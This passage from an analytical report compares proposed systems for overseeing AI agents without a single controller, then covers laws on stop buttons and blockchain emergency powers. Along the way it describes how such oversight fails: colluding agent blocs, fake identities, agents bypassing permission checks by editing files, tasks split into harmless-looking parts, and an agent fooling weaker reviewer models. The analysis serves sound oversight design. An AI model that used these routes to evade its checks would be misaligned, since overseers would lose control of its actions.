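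Agreement is harder to reach on open-weight models. If a future model could help a novice to kill millions of people, inspecting its developer after publication would not recall any copies. Someone would have to prevent the release or watch the people who downloaded the model. Preventing the release leaves the model with its developer and whoever has authority over it, which is the concentration of power that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Watching everyone who has a copy comes close to the surveillance that Bostrom considered.

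## Can AI agents be overseen without a single controller?

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is about to pay $400,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed in an email that morning. The email may have come from the supplier or a fraudster. Today the company that runs the agent usually decides how carefully to check such a payment. Researchers have proposed three ways to share that control: dividing it among agents, software and people; asking a network of auditors for approval; and giving outsiders proof of which rules applied.

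### Agents make the rules and people judge

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) worry about agents with different owners working together, because the agents plan the work, carry it out and judge the results, and no human can see the whole process. Ruan and Zhang call this the "Logic Monopoly". The agents hold this monopoly as a group, and no company holds it, so breaking it would not necessarily make any company less powerful.

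Their design gives rule-making to agents, execution to software and judgement to humans. The payment would go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes a plan that includes the payment, and at least five agents sponsor it.
2. The agents debate the options and rank them. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part.
3. Software checks the winning plan against limits that humans have set, such as the budget. An AI "clerk" then turns the plan into a smart contract.
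4. An agent wins the job and carries it out. Software compares its behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if the two differ too much.
5. A human Override Panel reviews any freeze and can punish the agent's owner, for example by taking part of a deposit.

The checks on the plan would not reveal that the bank details were false. For valuable tasks, several agents can repeat the work and compare results. This might expose the fraud if one of them treated the email as suspect.

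The Override Panel looks a lot like a security council. It needs at least five members, preferably seven, and it can freeze and unfreeze work, punish owners and amend the constitution. Its members' deposits add up to the value of the project, so corrupting five of seven would cost about 71% of that value. Someone who could steal the whole value would still profit, although Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational.

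The clerks, four AI agents that come with the system, are another concentration of power. They register identities, run debates, supply evidence and write the contracts. They can't vote, but Ruan and Zhang treat them as trustworthy and leave the question of what a corrupt clerk could do for later work.

### A network of auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors who stake tokens to take part. Simple programs check arithmetic and formats, language models check reasoning, and human experts take the hardest or most serious cases. Before paying the supplier, the agent would send the network its purpose, the details and a justification. The agent writes that justification itself, so the auditors depend partly on the agent they are reviewing.

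Software picks the auditors at random, and those with more tokens at stake are more likely to be chosen. Each auditor submits a scrambled vote and reveals it only after voting closes, so auditors can't copy each other's votes. The general rule requires approval from auditors with about two-thirds of the committee's stake, but the rule for agents' actions mentions only a majority.

This difference matters because Huang and colleagues assume that honest human experts are wrong 30% of the time and that up to 10% of experts are malicious. The table applies those figures to auditors with equal stakes, on the assumption that the malicious ones always vote the wrong way.

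| Approvals needed | Chance that a legitimate payment passes | Chance that a fraudulent payment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 39% | 7% |
| 11 of 21 | 89% | 11% |

Huang and colleagues report an 84.7% chance that the 4-of-5 committee approves a valid request, but their own formula gives 39%. At that rate, the committee would refuse most of a company's legitimate payments. A larger committee does better, but 21 expert reviews at $1 to $10 each would cost up to $210.

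In the paper's example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote. An auditor who votes incorrectly earns nothing and may lose 8 units, and the chance of that loss rises to 50% for auditors with poor records. An honest expert therefore makes at least 3 units per decision on average, while an auditor who always votes wrongly can expect to lose up to 4.

But a corrupt auditor could vote honestly for months and then approve one fraudulent payment for a bribe, losing at most 8 units and some reputation. Huang and colleagues hope that random selection and secret votes will make such bribes hard to arrange. A more basic problem is that the network counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the final decision, so an expert who notices a fraud that everyone else missed could lose money.

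### Receipts that outsiders can check

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that leaves the decision with one service but makes that decision easier to check. The service consults three sets of rules before an agent acts. In one example, the company's permission might allow payments of up to $500,000. The company's "constitution", a signed list of rules for the agent's behaviour, might require a person to approve any change of bank details. The bank's description of the action might mark the transfer as irreversible. The service applies the strictest answer, so the payment would wait for a person to approve it.

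The service then issues a receipt showing the proposed action, the version of each set of rules, what each set required and the final decision. The agent signs the receipt, and the service then signs both the contents and the agent's signature, so later tampering would show. An auditor who has the receipt, the public keys and the old rules can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. The log in Joshi and colleagues' prototype, by contrast, was not tamper-evident.

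If a manager deleted the rule about bank details the night before the payment, an outsider could use the receipt to prove that the rule was missing when the money left. The outsider could not stop the payment, because only the service, which Kaul and colleagues themselves call "centralized", can permit or deny an action.

Rerunning a decision also does not reveal whether the information it used was false. If the agent had wrongly recorded that the supplier confirmed the new details by phone, the same rules would give the same wrong answer. An outsider cannot check an action that produced no receipt, or a decision that depended on rules the company keeps secret.

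### How much of this exists?

Of the systems discussed here, only open registries are in public use. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for registries where people can list agents, leave feedback on them and record claims that someone has validated the agents' work. The purchasing agent could use such a registry to look up the supplier's agent before paying.

| System | In public use | Tested | Only specified |
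|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registries | Agents' identities and feedback | Researchers have studied real use | Nothing to prevent fake identities, which the standard leaves to other systems |
| TRUST | None reported | Agents on two standard sets of tasks | A staked network approving real payments |
| AgentCity | None reported | A pilot with five agents and mock contracts | The full system |
| AgentBound | None reported | No results yet | The receipts and a benchmark for testing them |

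Huang and colleagues compared agents with and without TRUST on WebArena and AgentBench, two sets of practice tasks. With TRUST, the share of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. But the paper gives almost no detail about the method, such as what counted as harmful or who the auditors were.

The test probably did not use the full network for most actions. TRUST added an average delay of 0.34 seconds, while a review by programs and language models normally takes about 7.5 seconds, so at most about one action in 22 could have had a full review. The other experiments, including studies with 30 people, mainly test whether auditors can find faults in a model's reasoning, which is a different task from approving payments.

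Ruan and Zhang planned a much larger simulation, which was still in progress as of the April 2026 version of their paper. It would put 200 agents through 200 rounds of shared work under four arrangements: no rules, rules given only as instructions, rules enforced by contracts, and the full system. Each arrangement would run ten times. Cooperative agents would make up 60% of the population, self-interested agents 25% and hostile agents 15%.

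Halfway through the simulation, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable agents and declare one finished piece of work a failure. A program with fixed rules would replace the human judges, so the simulation could not show whether real judges would be competent or honest.

Five of the new agents would vote as a bloc to test whether the system could detect them. They would submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang accept is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. The test is also weaker than they calculate. With ten runs and their standard of proof, the system would have to detect the bloc every time to pass. If it detected 80% of such blocs, its chance of passing would be about 11%, rather than the 55% they give.

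### One person can look like many

Having many reviewers offers little protection if one person controls most of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found this weakness in ERC-8004 registries, where many identities were placeholders, much of the feedback was coordinated, and manipulating an agent's reputation was cheap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little activity, with most of the useful evidence concentrated in a small group of agents.

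In an open registry, no single issuer can refuse an identity, but a fraudster can easily create a hundred agents that praise one another. Someone could check that each agent has a different owner, but that person would become a gatekeeper. Charging for each identity would avoid the need for a gatekeeper but favour people who can afford more identities.

AgentCity combines these defences. A clerk links each agent to a human owner, and agents pay a deposit to join. But an owner may have several agents, each with its own vote, so a wealthy owner could still have a lot of influence. The system checks for agents that vote suspiciously alike. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it may miss small groups, or groups that cooperate only on important votes.

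In TRUST, influence depends on stake, so opening more accounts does not by itself increase it. But as with votes by token holders, this gives the most power to whoever has the most tokens. Someone with 30% of the stake, split among many accounts, would control at least four of the five seats on about 3% of committees. They would need 23 attempts for a better-than-even chance of getting one. Because TRUST returns a rejected request to the agent to plan again, an attacker might get those attempts unless the network limited them.

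Huang and colleagues propose a cap on each participant's stake, but someone with many accounts could get around it. Their sample code for sensitive actions is weaker still, because it requires two names on a list of approvers but does not check that the names are different or that anyone on the list approved. The code is only an illustration, but anyone who copied it could end up with no reviewers.

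### Different models can make the same mistakes

Even reviewers with different owners may not be independent if they use the same AI model. Suppose five models review the payment, four must approve it, and each has a 5% chance of missing the fraud, the error rate Huang and colleagues assume for language models. If their mistakes were independent, the fraud would pass about once in 33,000 cases. If all five ran the same model and made the same mistakes, it would pass once in 20. If all five shared only a fifth of their mistakes, it would still pass at least once in 100.

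Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using models from different families, but this probably helps less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the models' training data may have included some of the answers, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

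*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared general language models with specialised judging models, is closer to the task of reviewing a payment. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised judge, even at higher effort. The study counted disagreement with human ratings as error, so some of the errors may come from the ratings themselves. It also covered only two specialised judges, and others might do better.

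Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If this trend continues, AI reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those will be mistakes they all make. Adding human experts should help, since people presumably make different mistakes from models, but not if the experts ask the same models for advice.

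### Fast agents and small payments

Speed is not a serious problem for one $400,000 payment, because a supplier can usually wait a day. TRUST takes between one and five minutes when people take part, and its slowest option allows up to 24 hours.

But a fraudster could get the agent to make 400 payments of $1,000 instead. If five experts reviewed each one, the reviews would cost between $2,000 and $20,000. A company would probably exempt small payments to avoid that expense, and the fraud would then escape review. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an attack that splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

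Limiting how many times an agent may use a permission can help. Tallam also cites a proof by Parakhin that permissions limited only by time are unsafe for fast agents. An agent that makes ten payments a second could make 600 before a one-minute permission expired. A permission for five payments would stop it after five, however fast it worked. The company would still have to choose a sensible limit, but nobody would need to notice the fraud within seconds.

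### Who pays for a mistake, and who can change the rules?

Ruan and Zhang would hold the agent's owner responsible. Their system links every agent, and any agents it creates, to a person whose deposit is at risk. But the deposit may be much smaller than the loss, and they accept that an owner willing to lose the deposit can keep misbehaving until someone notices. In TRUST, auditors who approved the fraud would lose nothing if the rest of the committee agreed with them. The stated purposes of the network's insurance fund are disputes and penalties, not repaying the company. AgentBound's receipts could help a court decide who was at fault, but they do not settle that question.

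The power to change the review software is at least as important as the power to review a payment. In AgentCity, only humans can change the basic contracts, through the Override Panel. In TRUST, token holders' votes on upgrades are weighted by stake, so the same large holders could dominate both the reviews and the rules for reviewing. In AgentBound, the owner writes the constitution, and whoever runs the service controls the program that applies it.

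The underlying blockchain may also have a controller. Huang and colleagues recommend collecting votes on Arbitrum and recording final decisions on Ethereum. Arbitrum's security council could presumably submit votes in auditors' names, much as it sent transactions in the thieves' names, so nine council signatures might be enough to override a network of thousands.

### Can the company ignore the reviewers?

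TRUST connects to an agent through software that intercepts the agent's requests to use tools. The company running the agent installs that software and could remove it. Even a check that stays in place may miss some actions. Tallam cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the check because the agent made the changes by editing files.

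Auditors can reliably stop a payment only if the money cannot move without them. The company could keep its funds in a smart contract that releases them only with the network's approval. But it could not then pay its suppliers when the auditors were offline or wrongly refused. Most companies would presumably keep an emergency key, and whoever held it could overrule the network.

Model developers also have power over the reviewers. If one developer hosted the models behind more than a third of the votes, it could cut those reviewers off and block any payment that needed two-thirds approval. If it hosted more than two-thirds, it could retrain its models to approve whatever it wanted. Ruan and Zhang assume that developers are honest, and suggest using several developers in case one is not.

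Reviewers could escape this control by running open-weight models on their own computers. Huang and colleagues suggest specially trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which their original developers could not switch off. But these models are small and old, and a much more capable agent might easily write a justification that fools them.

Whatever the auditors decided, the company hosting the purchasing agent could still switch it off, and the agent's developer could still retrain it. If the money were locked in a contract, the auditors could at least veto the company's spending, which is a real limit on its power. That veto would not help against an agent that can do harm without spending money, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face without having to pay anyone.

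## Do laws require control or discourage it?

Some laws require a company to be able to stop its system. Others discourage control by putting duties on anyone who can stop or change a system, which gives builders a reason to make sure nobody can. Courts and police may also ask whoever holds an emergency power to use it in ways the builder never planned.

| Rule | What it does about control | Force |
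|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires a way for people to stop high-risk AI systems | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Data Act, Article 36 | Requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements | Binding, though the EU was negotiating changes to the Act in July 2026 |
| Financial Action Task Force test | Treats people with "control or sufficient influence" as a financial business | Guidance to governments |
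| EU crypto regulation | Leaves out fully decentralised services | Binding, though the exemption is in the preamble |
| US Clarity Act | Would exempt trading protocols that no person or group can control | A bill when the House passed it in July 2025 |
| *Van Loon v. Treasury* | Stops the US Treasury from sanctioning unchangeable contracts as property | Binding precedent in three US states |
| The Oasis order, 2023 | Made a company use its access to recover stolen assets | Bound the parties to one case |
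| FBI notice, October 2026 | Asks operators to block stolen funds | A request |

### Europe's stop button

The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This duty does not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU postponed it in June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

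The overseers must be able to override the system's output and stop the system. humanoversaight's *Article 14* describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For an agent, reaching a safe state may be the hard part. An agent that handles university applications could stop safely between applicants, but not so easily after sending half the rejections and none of the offers.

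Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education and the administration of justice. The university's agent would probably be high-risk, but the flight-booking and purchasing agents probably would not, so their operators could decide whether to have a stop button.

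Article 14 does not have to concentrate power in the developer, who can build in the controls or specify controls for customers to set up. Each university using a system could therefore have its own stop button. Within each university, though, one employee may be enough to overrule the system. The article requires two people only where a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Both must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This resembles a 2-of-2 multisig, except that both people can work for the same employer. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police and border authorities, whose mistakes may do the most harm.

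Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach is a poor fit for agents, because companies build agents to work largely without people. The word "effectively" should rule out assigning one employee with a button to watch 500 agents, but someone has to decide how many agents are too many. The Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in writing them could weaken the limits on agents. Companies will have to comply with the Act, though, whereas the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

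### A narrow rule for smart contracts

Article 36 of the Data Act sets similar requirements for certain smart contracts. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists them: strong access controls, an archive of the code and transaction data, a safe way to end or interrupt the contract, and terms that match the underlying agreement.

The article's title limits it to smart contracts that execute data-sharing agreements, and Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus Package major changes to the Data Act proposed* reads it the same way. This limit is easy to miss because the article applies to the "vendor of an application using smart contracts", which out of context could mean almost any DeFi company. If a tractor maker sells engine data to an insurer and a smart contract releases the data after each payment, the vendor of the application must make sure that someone can stop that contract. Balancer's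 pools are outside the rule because they trade tokens and do not execute data-sharing agreements.

A contract that nobody can stop can't comply with Article 36. But the article doesn't specify how many people it should take to stop a contract, or require any of them to be independent of the vendor.

The European Commission proposed two sets of changes to its digital laws in November 2025, both called the Digital Omnibus. The one on AI became law in July 2026 and set the new dates for Article 14. The other would change the Data Act, and law firms describe its effect on the Act's requirements for smart contracts differently. Bird & Bird and Taylor Wessing report that it would remove them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that it would replace them with a link to harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request.

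A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) supports the first interpretation, since it refers to a "proposed deletion". It accepts that the rules are burdensome and uncertain, but argues for keeping minimum requirements on security, control and auditing. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the member states' compromise text as still open to negotiation. Until the EU adopts a change, vendors have to follow the current Article 36.

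### Duties for whoever has control

Most countries write the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, into their own laws. Under the FATF's 2021 guidance on virtual assets, software by itself is not a financial business. But the people who create, own or operate a DeFi service may count as one if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over it, even if the service looks decentralised. They would then have to register or get a licence, identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

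Under the guidance, the ability to set or change a service's parameters is one sign of influence. Drift's council could do this, so it would have struggled to argue that it had no influence. A council that can only pause the service is harder to classify, because it can't change any terms but can decide whether anyone trades.

RUSI asks whether FATF and governments are adapting quickly enough to the growing power of private companies. Regulators should easily identify Tether or Circle with a test based on control, but the test is much less useful against a thief who uses a protocol that nobody runs.

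According to the preamble of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should be exempt. The regulation does cover partly decentralised services, but it does not define "fully".

An all-or-nothing exemption rewards a team for giving up its last key but not for sharing control. Suppose a team replaces its 2-of-5 multisig with an elected 9-of-12 council and gives users 30 days to leave before any change. Users are much better protected, but the service may still be only partly decentralised and so remain regulated. If the team destroyed its keys instead, it might escape the regulation.

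The EU's rules could conflict. If a company ran a marketplace that sold data for crypto tokens, Article 36 would require a way to stop its contracts. The company's ability to stop them would be evidence that its service was not fully decentralised.

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would divide oversight of crypto markets between two federal agencies. The House version exempts decentralised trading protocols, unless one person, or a group acting in concert, has the authority to control the protocol or materially alter how it works. A governance system open to all would not count as such a group.

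A security council might, because nine people who sign together look a lot like a group acting in concert, although their lawyers could argue that a brief pause does not materially alter anything. The House version of the bill therefore favours votes over councils, even though votes are usually too slow to stop a theft and councils are sometimes fast enough. Votes may not be less concentrated either, since the result can depend on a few large holders. The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and Senate committees worked on their own versions.

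### A court protects contracts that nobody can change

Having no control at all brought a clear legal advantage in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided in November 2024. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' crypto so that outsiders can't easily trace it. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use, and six users sued.

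The Treasury relied on a law that lets it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change its main contracts, so nobody could stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using them. The court concluded that those contracts were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

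If Tornado Cash's developers had kept a key that could shut out thieves, that key would have been evidence that somebody owned the contracts. Not having one protected Tornado Cash in court, but also made it useful to North Korea.

The ruling is narrow. It binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, interprets a statute that Congress could amend, and does not protect contracts that someone can still change. It also does not protect the developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. Prosecutors had pointed to parts of the service that the developers still ran, such as its website.

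### When a court can order the rescue

Unlike Tornado Cash's developers, Oazo had kept administrative access to its contracts, which it said was only for protecting users during an attack. Its Oasis application held assets from the Wormhole theft. In February 2023, security researchers showed that a flaw in this access would let Oazo move assets out of a user's vault. Within days, the English High Court ordered Oazo to move the stolen assets out.

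Travers Smith understand that Oazo never meant to have this ability, but point out that having it made recovery through a court possible. A judge has little reason to order something nobody can do. Once a company can do it, a victim with a good claim has someone to take to court, and the company can't legally refuse an order. If Oazo had given up its access a month earlier, it could truthfully have told the court it was unable to help.

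When stolen crypto reached an exchange or another company that holds assets for customers, English courts had usually made an order against that company. Assets in a thief's own wallet were much harder to recover. After Oasis and Arbitrum, Travers Smith suggest that victims map who governs each blockchain and application the money passes through. A victim's lawyer would then search for upgrade keys much as an attacker does. Other creditors would do the same, as shown by the families with claims against North Korea who are seeking the ether frozen on Arbitrum.

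The Oasis order is limited as a precedent because the case is unreported, so other courts have no published judgment to follow. The order also doesn't oblige everyone with a key to rescue every victim, because a victim still needs a valid claim, a court with jurisdiction and a judge who thinks the order is fair.

A broader question is whether people who control a system must help before a court orders them to. In *Tulip Trading* (2023), a company argued that Bitcoin's developers owed legal duties to owners who had lost access to their coins. The Court of Appeal decided only that the argument was serious enough for a trial. Travers Smith, who acted in the case, think the answer depends on how much control the developers have. They describe changing Bitcoin as possible but very costly, financially and socially. The argument would be easier to make against a council that can change a rollup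 with nine signatures. Travers Smith also warn that calling a body a DAO will not settle the matter.

### The FBI asks operators to block stolen funds

Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published its notice asking the industry to block transactions linked to the thieves' addresses. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) counts 628 addresses in the notice: 608 on Ethereum, 19 on Bitcoin and one on Solana.

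Exchanges routinely receive requests like this, but the FBI also addressed people who run basic infrastructure. The Tribune's *North Korea behind over USD 6 billion Binance crypto theft, says FBI* (2026) lists operators of RPC nodes and THORNodes among those addressed. RPC nodes pass transactions from people's wallets to a blockchain. THORNodes run THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without a company holding them.

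In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI had already encouraged RPC node operators, bridges and DeFi services to block the thieves' transactions. That notice listed 51 addresses, all on Ethereum. The list is now about 12 times as long, and the FBI has extended its request to THORNode operators.

Both notices also cover transactions "derived from" the listed addresses, which makes them much harder for an operator to follow. Greig reports Elliptic's finding that the Binance thieves had used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI's list is only about 5% as long. An operator who wanted to block the rest would need software that continuously checks everyone's transactions, and would still have that software after the Binance case ended.

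The newsletter inbitcoinwetrust makes a related point about bitcoin. Bitcoin's rules have no way to refuse a valid payment based on where the coins came from. But if most exchanges and wallet services refuse it, the owner's coins are hard to spend even though they are still valid. The worry is fair, but the newsletter sometimes writes as if this had already happened to ordinary users and offers little evidence that it has.

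Another newsletter, crypto research regulation lab (2026), notes that the FBI did not say which law requires operators to screen transactions. The notice alone does not create such a duty, but US sanctions separately forbid Americans to deal in the North Korean government's property. An operator who has seen the list would find it harder to claim ignorance. It is less clear whether merely passing on a transaction counts as dealing in property.

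According to Greig, several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone. That is a good answer if true, but if a platform's team has an upgrade key, a court could order the team to use it.

*US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) reports that federal agents also used court orders against North Korea's operations. A judge must review the evidence before issuing an order, and the person who loses the money can usually challenge it. An operator who blocks a payment because of a notice may not tell the customer why.

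### Why a builder might destroy a useful key

In the earlier illustration, the protocol's council saved an expected $2.2 million a year compared with having no emergency power. If having the council also made the protocol's team legally responsible for checking its customers, at a cost of $3 million a year, destroying the council's keys would save more than it cost.

But whoever makes the decision doesn't usually bear both costs. Users receive most of the $2.2 million, while the team pays for the lawyers and risks prosecution. The team might destroy the keys to avoid a bill of $100,000, even though its users would lose far more.

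Once a team that keeps its keys has frozen a thief's account, it can no longer say that freezing is impossible when a sanctions authority, a creditor or a foreign court asks it to freeze another. Tether has accepted the role of handling such requests, and is large enough to pay people to assess each one. A team of six probably can't, and may find it safer to agree to them all. The duties that come with control therefore add to the fixed costs that already favour large operators.

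The founders could also act dishonestly by giving up the formal keys but keeping their influence. They could still write every upgrade and expect validators to install it, much like the hidden elites Jo Freeman described. FATF's phrase "sufficient influence" could cover them. But it might also cover an honest team that destroyed its keys and stayed on to fix bugs, so that team can't be sure that giving up power will end its duties.

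AI companies have less to gain from giving up control, at least for high-risk systems in the EU. The AI Act assigns duties by a company's role, such as supplying or using a system, rather than by who holds a key. Once Article 14 applies, a supplier that made a high-risk system impossible to stop would be violating it. Releasing the system as open source would not remove the supplier's duties, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

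Legislators could similarly require smart contract developers to include a stop function before release. That would prevent a team from escaping regulation by destroying its keys, but it would also outlaw contracts that people value because nobody can interfere with them. Tornado Cash's main contracts would keep running whatever duties a legislature gave the people who wrote them.

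## Which design choices limit the power that control creates?

A team that keeps its emergency powers can still limit them. It can choose which powers to grant, how narrow to make them, who starts and confirms an intervention, how long it lasts and how much notice users get. It also has to decide who sits on the council, what the council publishes and how users can leave. Most of these limits hinder the response to a real attack, usually by slowing it.

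### A pause without an upgrade

The most valuable limit is to let someone pause a system without letting them change its code. The OP Foundation used to be able to pause OP Mainnet and also switch it to a mode in which only the foundation proposed and challenged summaries of the rollup's balances. Under Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, only the security council can now make that switch. Acting alone, the foundation can stop withdrawals to Ethereum as pause deputy, but it can't restart them or change any code. A dishonest foundation could still lock up people's money for months, but it could not take the money by itself. However, a pause doesn't repair anything, so users have to wait until enough people sign a fix.

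A list of forbidden actions limits a council less if the council can also replace the code. Relay, a service for moving money between blockchains, states that its council cannot create balances or withdraw users' funds. But a supermajority of the council can replace the contract that approves withdrawals, so a captured supermajority could presumably install one that approves withdrawals to its own members.

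Powers can also be broader than they look. Any one member of Relay's council can suspend a single approved withdrawer. Because withdrawals currently go through one contract, suspending it would stop new withdrawals for everyone.

L2BEAT's framework limits councils most at Stage 2, where they may step in immediately only for errors that the chain itself can detect. Polygon's zkEVM rollup, for example, enters an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same batch of transactions. A council with this limit can't act quickly on a flaw that produces no such contradiction. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin therefore calls it a mistake to rush to Stage 2 if that takes effort away from strengthening the proof system. L2BEAT also cautions that its stages measure decentralisation, not security, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe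 Stage 2 rollup. A new protocol should probably give its council broader power at first and narrow it as the code proves reliable.

### The operator pauses and the council repairs

L2BEAT recommends letting a rollup's operator pause it quickly and leaving upgrades to the council. The operator usually runs the sequencer, the computer that orders transactions, so it can immediately stop the rollup or refuse a thief's transactions. The thief could try to get around this by submitting transactions through Ethereum, and the rollup must eventually accept them. If the rollup delays those transactions, the council has time to study the problem.

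Separating the power to pause from the power to upgrade also makes it harder to rush the council with an invented emergency. If the operator has already stopped the losses, members have much less reason to sign anything in a hurry. The council would still approve public, audited upgrades, and would make instant ones only where a pause does not help.

The drawback is that the fastest power goes to the operator, the party that users may most need protection from. An operator could pause withdrawals just as its customers were leaving for a rival. To limit this, L2BEAT says the pause must expire automatically, and it suggests giving the power to pause to a "staked" operator, meaning one with a deposit at risk.

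Optimism's foundation can pause with a single key. OP Labs' *Proposal Preview* explains that the foundation previously kept pause transactions that its members had signed in advance, and had to sign new ones after some upgrades. The proposed key could authorise only a pause, and the foundation would replace it about every three months. The foundation also wanted permission to share the key with outside organisations such as OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software. Sharing the key makes a quick response more likely but creates more places from which it could be stolen.

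Another option, suggested by Buterin, is to let any one council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which gives the others time to act. False alarms would be common. If each of twelve members independently had a 10% chance of acting wrongly, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. That risk may be tolerable for a short delay, but it would be far too high if one member could approve an upgrade alone.

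Software can also start an intervention. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, which lets a protocol define events that should never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming open to forced sale within one transaction. The sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a rule, which can prevent even a theft that takes a single transaction. The rollup Linea adopted the system in January 2026. If the protocol's rules are correct, the system has zero false positives by construction, as Elem and Talmon claim. A bad rule would block honest users every time. The operator also still controls whether the sequencer enforces the rules.

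### Who confirms the emergency?

States of emergency raise a similar problem in constitutional law. If the body that declares an emergency also gains power from it, it has a reason to declare emergencies unnecessarily. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) compares ways of granting emergency powers. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who held exceptional powers for at most six months. In France, the president can assume exceptional powers under Article 16 of the constitution after consulting other officials. Charles de Gaulle did so in April 1961, when generals in Algiers rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

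L2BEAT's July 2026 study shows how four rollups divide these roles.

| Rollup | Signatures needed in an emergency | How members get their seats | Operator's role | What the council can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | Token holders elect six at a time | No special emergency power | Upgrade the core contracts immediately and veto the DAO's upgrades |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | Elections for two groups with staggered one-year terms | The OP Foundation can pause, and must agree to upgrades | Pause the chain and switch off the open proof system, but not upgrade |
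| Celo | 6 of 8 | No elections or fixed rotation | The company cLabs must agree to upgrades | Similar to Optimism |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 | Taiko's team chose them | Its employees are among the members | Upgrade most contracts immediately |

Optimism comes closest to separating the ability to declare an emergency from power over the code. The foundation can declare an emergency by pausing, but this gives it no new power over the code, and the council can't upgrade without the foundation. The drawback is that either body can delay an urgent repair.

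Arbitrum's and Taiko's councils decide for themselves whether an emergency exists and then use the power the emergency gives them. Arbitrum's council did this when it seized the KelpDAO thief's ether. This is less worrying on Arbitrum, where the council is elected, than on Taiko, where the team chose the people who would judge the team's own claim of an emergency.

### How long does a pause last?

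An expiry date means that users don't have to persuade anyone to restart the system. The limits vary widely.

| Type of pause | Who can start it | Longest duration | What it takes to pause again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism's deputy pause | The holder of one key | 6 months | The council restores the power |
| ZKsync's soft freeze | 3 council members | 12 hours | An emergency upgrade, once the council has used both freezes |
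| ZKsync's hard freeze | 9 council members | 7 days | The same |

Optimism's six-month limit on pauses is made up of two three-month limits. The deputy can pause a single chain, then pause every chain in the group shortly before the first pause expires. To trap one chain's users for the full six months, an operator would also have to stop withdrawals on all the others, which would be hard to do quietly.

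Six months is still a long time to wait for one's savings. The council can lift the pause early, but this takes 10 of its 13 members, so any four could keep it in place until it expires by refusing. After a pause expires, it can't be repeated until the council resets the mechanism, but lifting a pause early resets the mechanism automatically. A dishonest deputy could then pause again straight away, so the council should dismiss the deputy before lifting the pause. Optimism's *Superchain Configuration* also lets the council, but not the deputy, extend an active pause by restarting its timer.

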